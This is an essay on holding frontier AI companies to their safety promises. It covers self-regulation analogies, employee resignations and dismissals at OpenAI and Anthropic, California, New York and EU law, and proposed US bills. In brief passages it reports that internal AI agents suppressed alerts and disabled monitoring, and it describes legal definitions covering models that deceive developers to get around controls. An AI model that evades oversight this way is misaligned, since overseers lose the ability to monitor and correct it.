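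The companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the model Hassabis had proposed in July. American law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to the authority. It can fine or expel them, and expulsion generally puts a firm out of that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and approves most of its rules. These powers come from statute, and the brokers could not have created them by agreement.

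The AI companies had at first also wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, so the companies went ahead without federal oversight. Stan noted that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. Without a law, the strongest penalty it could impose would probably be expulsion, and an expelled company could keep selling its models.

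Expulsion might still hurt a company if customers or insurers insisted on membership. A hospital or a bank might prefer a certified model for fear of being sued, and the more customers felt that way, the more a company would lose by leaving. But such demand would take years to develop, and it would do little to restrain a company that wanted to use a dangerous model internally.

The absence of other competitors is a bigger problem. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. He may have feared that three rivals would write rules to suit themselves. That fear is reasonable, because testing standards can favour the companies that already meet them. But a body without Meta or xAI would leave out at least two competitors. If each of those two independently had an even chance of releasing something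 dangerous, the chance that both held back would be only 25%, below the 30% that the leader in the earlier example needs. Without a penalty, even complete trust among the three members would therefore not be enough.

### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Other dangerous industries have also made joint pledges, and two American programmes had very different results. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. The industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that every member had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties.

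King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Members reduced their emissions no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its requirements.

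A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found a worse result. After allowing for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Signing a list of principles seems unlikely to make a manager pollute more, but membership may have reassured regulators and neighbours, who then put less pressure on the companies. The association began to require outside certification in the 2000s.

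These researchers could measure whether the voluntary programme worked only because American law had required chemical plants to report their toxic releases since the late 1980s. They could also compare members with non-members. Wang and colleagues had neither advantage, because no law required AI companies to report comparable data, and nearly every important American developer had signed, which left few non-signatories to compare.

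Nuclear operators built a much stronger system after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sent teams of experienced engineers, some borrowed from other utilities, to inspect each plant for about two weeks. It graded the plants, and the chief executives heard the results together at a private annual meeting. The industry's insurer considered the grades when setting premiums. Joseph Rees (1994) called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another serious accident at any one plant could put them all out of business.

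Peer pressure had limits. By Rees's account, the institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the utility's directors a scathing assessment, and the utility's two most senior executives soon left. The institute's inspectors had understood the problem well before the shutdown, but they got the changes they wanted only after the regulator acted.

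Like the nuclear operators, each AI company has a selfish interest in its rivals' safety, because an incident at one can affect them all. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, led to demands for regulation of the whole industry. But most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so an engineer from one could walk through another's control room without learning anything that would help win customers from it. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI's unreleased models would learn a great deal that could help Anthropic compete. Peer inspection would therefore have to rely on outsiders or retired staff, who might know less about the newest systems.

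The utilities also kept their institute's reports confidential. This helped operators speak frankly about mistakes, but the public had to trust that somebody was acting on the reports. That was tolerable because a separate regulator could inspect any reactor and close it. Without such a regulator, the public would have to trust an AI standards body that kept its findings private much as it is now asked to trust the companies.

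### Pledges as drafts of law

The most persuasive defence of joint pledges is that they serve as drafts of later law. Legislators rarely know enough about a new technology to write good rules for it. A pledge lets companies test a practice, shows that it is affordable, and gives legislators wording to borrow. The signatories of the 2023 commitments intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. In the September accord, they and Trump agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

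The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework supports this defence. In 2025 California made publication a legal duty for the largest developers, with fines for those that do not follow what they publish. Most of them already had a framework by then, so the requirement was feasible. Companies that had kept the promise also had a reason to welcome the law, because it would bind competitors that had not.

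In 2023 OpenAI, Google and Meta promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models. In 2024 all three opposed a California bill that would have required the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year, and the governor vetoed it. The companies also objected to other parts of the bill, including its liability rules, and OpenAI argued that such regulation should be left to the federal government, so their opposition does not prove that they wanted to avoid outside testing. But two years later they were again promising independent audits, still voluntarily, and Congress was at an impasse.

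A company can publish a framework with little effort and decide what it says, whereas an independent audit may produce findings that the company would prefer not to have. If that difference explains why only one of the two promises became law, pledges are good drafts of the rules that companies find easy to accept. A promise to stop training a dangerous model would then probably be the hardest to turn into law. Two cases are too few to establish this, though, and governors and legislators had their own reasons for their decisions.

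A pledge can also take the place of a law. Duball described the September accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continued to oppose. A legislator who wanted to avoid a fight with the industry could now say that the companies were already dealing with the problem. The trade association behind Responsible Care had hoped, among other things, to prevent stricter regulation.

Companies that sincerely regard a pledge as a draft of legislation could include in it a date by which they would support enacting it, and name the bill. They could also let the public see whether their lobbyists backed that bill. A company could do all this without a rival's cooperation and without revealing trade secrets.

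## Employees as a check on leaders

Outsiders often learn that a company has broken a promise only because an employee tells them. An engineer may know which tests the company skipped, how many chips the safety researchers received, and what the chief executive said about both. Leaders also have a reason to listen to the best AI researchers, who are hard to replace and could easily find work at a competitor. Many of these researchers joined because of the mission, so if a leader abandons it, they lose part of what the company offered them.

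Pay and secrecy agreements make it harder for employees to act as a check on leaders. AI companies pay partly in equity, which employees earn by staying for a set time. Employees who delay a profitable model may reduce the value of their own equity, and those who quit early forfeit whatever they have not yet earned. Secrecy agreements limit what employees can say, often long after they leave.

The employees who object most also tend to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that those who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to go, which deprives it of its most determined critics. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety researchers would object to a reckless release. If half of the objectors resign each year, nobody else does, and one in five of the replacements would also object, the company has 24 objectors after one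 year and about 14 after two.

OpenAI has lost many such people, though not all of them left in protest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of AGI had left by August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Gizmodo reports that more people left later, including the leader of OpenAI's work on AGI readiness, and that the company dissolved two safety teams between 2024 and 2026.

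### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over the four years.

The promise was less generous than it sounded, because the words "to date" fixed the amount. If OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would be 2% of the new total. About six people told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to 20% of the 2023 amount, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One of them said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the last two years. Under the last arrangement, OpenAI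 could have supplied almost nothing for ten months and still claimed to be on schedule.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike's own account is consistent with theirs. When he resigned that month, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his broader complaint that safety had come second to new products. A week later, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger also left and suggested that OpenAI was sowing divisions among its staff, according to Fortune (2024).

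Employees were unusually well placed to monitor this promise, since the team knew exactly how many chips it had. But they had no way to enforce it, and the public heard about the shortfall only when the team's leaders were leaving. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Leike joined Anthropic and continued similar work there. His departure deprived OpenAI of a valuable researcher, but it also left fewer people inside the company with a reason to insist on the 20%.

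### The exit agreements

Days after Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had promised this. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo had refused that spring, giving up shares that accounted for 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that contained the provision and carried his signature. He may have been telling the truth, since chief executives sometimes sign documents they have not read closely. But even then, his good faith would not have protected the employees who relied on it.

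Less than a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. This is the clearest case of employees and former employees making a frontier AI company back down. Meeting the demand cost OpenAI little, and the issue mattered to nearly everyone there, because anyone might leave one day and want to keep their shares. The 20% promise was expensive, and leaders faced much less internal pressure to honour it because it mattered mainly to one team.

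OpenAI may have kept some of its power over former employees. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and harsh critic of the company, claims that in July 2025 it could still forbid them to sell their vested shares. Shares in an unlisted company are of little use to an owner who cannot sell them, so this power could discourage criticism even if OpenAI never used it.

The exposure also affected Anthropic. In July 2024, one of its founders acknowledged that some departing employees had signed non-disparagement agreements, and released them to raise safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a promise to its safety policy not to use such agreements in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

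### A right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, one of whom had previously worked at Anthropic. They asked AI companies to:

1. stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and never take away vested equity because of such criticism
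2. create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
3. support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets
4. not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to change this. Most of them had worked at the company with the most elaborate structure, a nonprofit whose board had just failed to remove its chief executive. They wrote that until governments could oversee the companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold them accountable. Ordinary whistleblower protection would not help much, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the dangers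 they had in mind were not yet illegal.

The companies had stronger reasons to resist the fourth request than the other three. An employee who sincerely believes that other channels have failed may be wrong, and could reveal a flaw that attackers then use. According to the letter, companies could avoid most such disclosures by providing a channel that employees trusted. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline. But the four people who signed while still working at OpenAI all withheld their names, so they evidently did not think it safe to criticise the company openly.

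### Coxon and Robinson resign

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up equity that would have begun to vest two months later. He kept his shares in OpenAI, and this financial stake in one of the companies he criticised makes his warning harder to dismiss as an attempt to profit.

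Coxon did not reveal any wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing ahead.

Neither company immediately responded to questions from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but some of Coxon's former colleagues spoke up. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems. Hubinger kept his job, which speaks well of Anthropic, since many companies would punish such public candour. It also means that the company's leaders already knew what Coxon was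 telling the public and were continuing anyway.

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about a million for Sharma's in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had since turned against data centres. He also points out that a warning can spread because it is already spreading, whether or not it is true. If so, employees cannot count on the next resignation having the same effect, even if the danger is greater.

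David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned a few weeks later and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his main argument that OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague who had experience keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe.

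OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had shelved a model days earlier. It also said it was strengthening its security and monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. But Robinson's complaint was about how the company works between such decisions. He wrote that he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time even to consider large changes, and concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside.

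### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluation nonprofit, when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

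OpenAI and the three employees it fired disagree about why they were dismissed. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her over her access to an executive's email, though she had been given that access for work and had asked the company to remove it. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies more than once, that the violations went beyond work with outside evaluators, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

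Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. Companies have to protect secrets, and an AI model's design could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But the dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI acted in good faith. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety committee and two internal advisory groups. They warned that if conduct that seemed normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is", and asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, which it could easily prove by publishing such rules.

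### Whether to leave

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, published an appeal to researchers at the frontier companies: "If you truly prioritize safety, it is time for you to leave" (Bengio, 2026). He acknowledged that staying gives them far more information and resources than the public has, but argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once used motivated reasoning himself to keep doing the work he loved.

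Bengio has an interest in the outcome because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI designed to be safe and wants to recruit these researchers. They could also weigh his advice against OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly after its researchers raised concerns. If those researchers had left a month earlier, there might have been nobody to raise the concerns. Korbak, Wang and Balesni also urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission", a week after losing their jobs there.

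Staying has a less obvious danger, however. James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in the Johnson administration, wrote in 1968 about officials who had doubts about the Vietnam War. George Ball, the most senior of them, regularly got to argue against escalation. He felt he had done his duty, his colleagues felt they had heard the other side, and the war continued. Doubters also told themselves that things would be worse if they resigned. Coxon described something similar among AI researchers, many of whom had accepted that the race would happen and focused on making their own part of it as safe as possible.

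Neither piece of advice suits everyone. A researcher who can point to a release that the company delayed because of their work has a good reason to stay, but the reason is much weaker for someone whose objections the company has heard politely for two years and never acted on. It might help employees to choose in advance what company decision would make them resign, and to tell colleagues, since it is easy to find excuses for staying once the decision arrives. Employees who made this commitment as a group would also have more bargaining power than if they resigned one at a time.

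### Staff pressure for and against leaders

The effect of the 2026 resignations is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack, which had already alarmed politicians and the companies. Altman promised outside evaluators wider access on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, but he was following Anthropic's example. OpenAI's chief scientist had said the day before Coxon resigned that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. The political effects are easier to trace to Coxon. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. The New York City Council also invited him to testify as it considered its own AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

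Employees have had less success in stopping particular decisions by their leaders. In early 2026, more than 450 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, about half of them anonymously, according to Engadget. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work at OpenAI, resigned in March over its dealings with the Pentagon (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). Google signed its classified contract in April despite the letter and Turner's private petition.

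OpenAI's staff have been much more willing to sign letters and petitions when Altman was on their side. In November 2023, after the board had removed him, 97% of the staff signed the letter that helped restore him. Only four current employees signed the letter of June 2024. In July 2026, 394 signed the petition to the US government about slowing AI development, but Altman endorsed the idea and said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios reported. Such a petition may persuade a government, but it puts little pressure on the chief executive.

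The letters asked for different things, and OpenAI had far more employees in 2026 than in 2023, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But the difference makes sense, because Altman's supporters in 2023 had a job offer from Microsoft and the support of nearly all their colleagues. Employees who oppose a leader often act alone, and they usually risk their jobs, their equity and their access to the work they care about. In a dispute between a popular founder and a board, the founder can therefore probably rely on the staff more than the board can.

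## Laws that turn promises into duties, and the good faith of officials

A founder whom neither the directors nor the staff can overrule still has to obey the law. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons. A legislature could harden that promise in five ways:

1. require the company to publish its testing policy and then follow it
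2. require outsiders to inspect the tests
3. protect employees who report that the company skipped them
4. make the company pay for the harm if it releases a dangerous model
5. forbid release until a public authority has approved the model

Under the first of these, the company still writes the policy, so a leader who wants a light duty can write a weak one. Inspectors and whistleblowers make a breach harder to hide, but a company that promised little can comply without doing much. Under laws that impose liability or require prior permission, a court or an agency decides what level of safety is enough.

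Legislators have mostly chosen the mildest option. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that regulation of frontier models should centre on companies implementing and publishing safety frameworks. In the American states this was partly a retreat, as several legislatures moved from liability towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

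### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework on ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally.

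The law specifies which topics a company's policy must cover but leaves the content to the company. A company has to define thresholds, for example, but it can set them where it likes. If the policy is vague, so is the legal duty to follow it. OpenAI must now follow its framework, but that framework still leaves OpenAI to judge whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon.

Under SB 53, a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law required Anthropic to explain the change, which it did, but not to keep the commitment. SB 53 does stop a leader from quietly ignoring a policy that is still on the company's website. Before 2026, mainly conscience and reputation prevented this.

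SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a company's compliance with its framework, but exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A chief executive who sincerely told the public that the tests were complete, without having asked anyone, would probably fail the second condition. This standard is more useful than sincerity alone because a court can examine what a reasonable person would have checked.

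Legislators added that exemption late, while they were weakening the bill in other ways. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists it among amendments that also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million. Under the final law, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025). An earlier version would have required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, as the committee noted at the time. SB 1047 had gone further, with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, that would be $100 million.

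Anthropic has voluntarily agreed to some of the inspection that California's law does not require. In September 2026, according to Ough, Amodei promised an outside evaluation team desks, access badges and the right to publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The offer is generous, but Anthropic can end it, as Google ended the arrangements for outside scrutiny of its AI work.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The term is narrowly defined. It includes a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured, and other harm only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around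 its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. The attack on Hugging Face, the best-known loss of control so far, may therefore not have triggered the duty to report.

The protection for employees is broader in one way than ordinary whistleblower law. It covers employees with reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. That addresses part of the complaint in the 2024 open letter from OpenAI and DeepMind staff. But the protection applies only to disclosures made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. An employee who takes the same concern to a journalist, or to an evaluation group such as METR, would have to rely on other protections.

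New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish, implement and follow their own frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unlike California, New York created an office with the power to make rules, housed in its Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. If the office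 uses that power boldly, companies may lose some of their freedom to decide what a framework contains.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more say. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

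A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. A company that follows the code writes a safety framework and decides how much risk it will accept, but it must consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and usually has to bring in outside evaluators.

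Companies must comply with the Act even if they refuse to sign the code. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still show the Commission that their models comply, though they may do so by other means. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market regardless of how Meta's shareholders vote, so Zuckerberg's majority of those votes does not help him here.

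| Law | In force | Who decides what the safety policy contains | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | The company | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | The company, subject to any rules the new office makes | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The company, subject to the Commission's judgment | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

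A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the amount of California's fine, in about ten minutes. The European maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. If delaying a dangerous model for a month would cost the company $400 million, California's fine would barely affect the decision. The European maximum would make delay cheaper if the leader thought the chance of paying it was above 27%. This comparison somewhat understates SB 53's deterrent effect, because a single launch might break the law in several ways and a finding against the company would hurt its reputation. The Commission has also had the power to fine for only four months, so it is too early to know how willing it is to use that power.

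### Enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic

The most important American case so far is California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The legal grounds that Xinhua describes, unfair competition and public nuisance, are both much older than SB 53, so Bonta did not need a special AI law to argue that the company had misled people about its safety.

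The penalties under the older laws are also uncertain. Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as one violation. OpenAI allegedly admitted roughly 53 incidents to investigators that it did not disclose publicly. If each counted as one violation by the company and one by its Foundation, the penalties would total about $265,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a violation instead. If a million people were misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The court orders Bonta wants are probably a greater threat to OpenAI than the penalties.

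According to Boone, the complaint also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Companies have an incentive not to publish embarrassing findings like this, because the findings can be used as evidence against them. Required reporting reduces this problem by making silence risky too.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so, like Bonta, it can treat a safety promise as a claim to customers that must be true. It has not announced a finding against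 either company, but Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

### Three proposals before Congress

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported the next day that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, more ambitious than those bills, that members had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

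| Proposal | Who would test models | What a company would need to release one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Approval in advance |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards |

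The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It is the only one of the three that deals directly with racing. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to effectively rule out fully automated AI research.

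A rule of this kind could succeed where the joint pledges have failed, by penalising a company for going ahead and making each leader more confident that American rivals were under the same limit. The leader's own good faith would then matter less. Foreign developers would remain a problem unless other governments adopted similar limits.

The testing would also have to be good. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a plan for a government gate before release, points out that such a gate binds only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". There are about five frontier companies. If each released four important models a year and each model needed a month of testing, two full-time teams could cope. But the SAFE AI Act would also require tests before companies use models internally, so the workload would be higher.

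None of the three proposals is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. His administration has meanwhile given the signatories of the September accord until 31 December to hire outside auditors, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

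### What officials did with their power in 2026

Laws are applied by officials, and outsiders can't know an official's intentions any better than they can know Altman's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that even a regulatory choke point built with the best intentions "will inevitably become a tool of political power". If that is right, regulation only makes the public rely on the good faith of officials instead of that of company leaders.

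On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to let the federal government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic withdrew both models altogether, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. They returned on 1 July, after Anthropic worked with the government on their security.

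On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited for official approval before a general launch in July. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration had in effect acquired a licensing regime without explicit authority from Congress.

The June episode shows that a government has much more force than a board, mission statement or safety framework, none of which had ever taken a frontier model off the market against its developer's wishes. It is weaker evidence of the government's good faith. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws, and even the Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, acknowledged that the action may have been legitimate. But the same administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the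 company's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, so the order could have come from a sincere fear of cyberattacks or from a desire to punish Anthropic.

Published criteria would have helped outsiders to judge, but the White House refused to release them. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only the participating companies would see how the government meant to test their models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted by PYMNTS). The law firm Jones Walker thought the federal arrangement ran on "relationships and goodwill rather than enforceable obligation", and the same could be said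 of the companies' own promises.

### Rules and discretion

These events are strong evidence against giving officials broad discretion, but much weaker evidence against written rules. Suppose a published rule blocks any model that lets novices complete more than 30% of the steps towards a weapon. If an agency blocked one company's model at 33% but allowed a rival's at 38%, the first company could show a judge both figures. Without a published limit, the agency could say it had weighed everything carefully, and nobody could show that it hadn't.

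Courts, elections and rival authorities can also constrain a public official in a way that shareholders do not constrain Musk or Zuckerberg. All three had some effect in 2026, though officials found ways around them too.

J. Benton Heath, a law professor, argued in Just Security in June that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system that had no basis in statute. The Commerce Department avoided that problem by using export controls, which have a statutory basis. Congress exempted most decisions under the export control law from the ordinary judicial review of government agencies, so Anthropic would have found the controls unusually hard to challenge in court. Courts played a larger part in the Pentagon dispute, where Anthropic won one ruling and lost another. A company that can sue and sometimes win is in a better position than DeepMind's founders were with Google.

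Elections are slow and cover many subjects at once, but November's gave the opposition control of congressional committees that can demand the secret framework. The division of power between the states and the federal government had a more direct effect, as California investigated and sued OpenAI while federal policy was still largely voluntary. Trump had tried to limit such state action with a December 2025 order that discouraged state AI laws and called for federal legislation to override them, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Congress has not passed such a law, and none of the three new proposals would override stronger state rules. Trump had more success with the Federal Trade Commission, whose two Democratic members he dismissed in March 2025.

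Officials can therefore escape these checks for months at a time, and perhaps for years if Congress lets them. Congress could still fix this by statute. The Center for American Progress wants it to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. People outside Meta could impose similar conditions on Zuckerberg's decisions about releasing models only by passing a law.

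### Capture and delay

Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate, because companies care intensely about each detail of a rule, while the large public that benefits from it is mostly busy with other things. Trump's June order on AI is an example. Lawfare recounts that he planned to sign a version in May with a 90-day review period but cancelled hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology leaders. Twelve days later he signed a version with a 30-day period. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the change as the industry's "latest victory".

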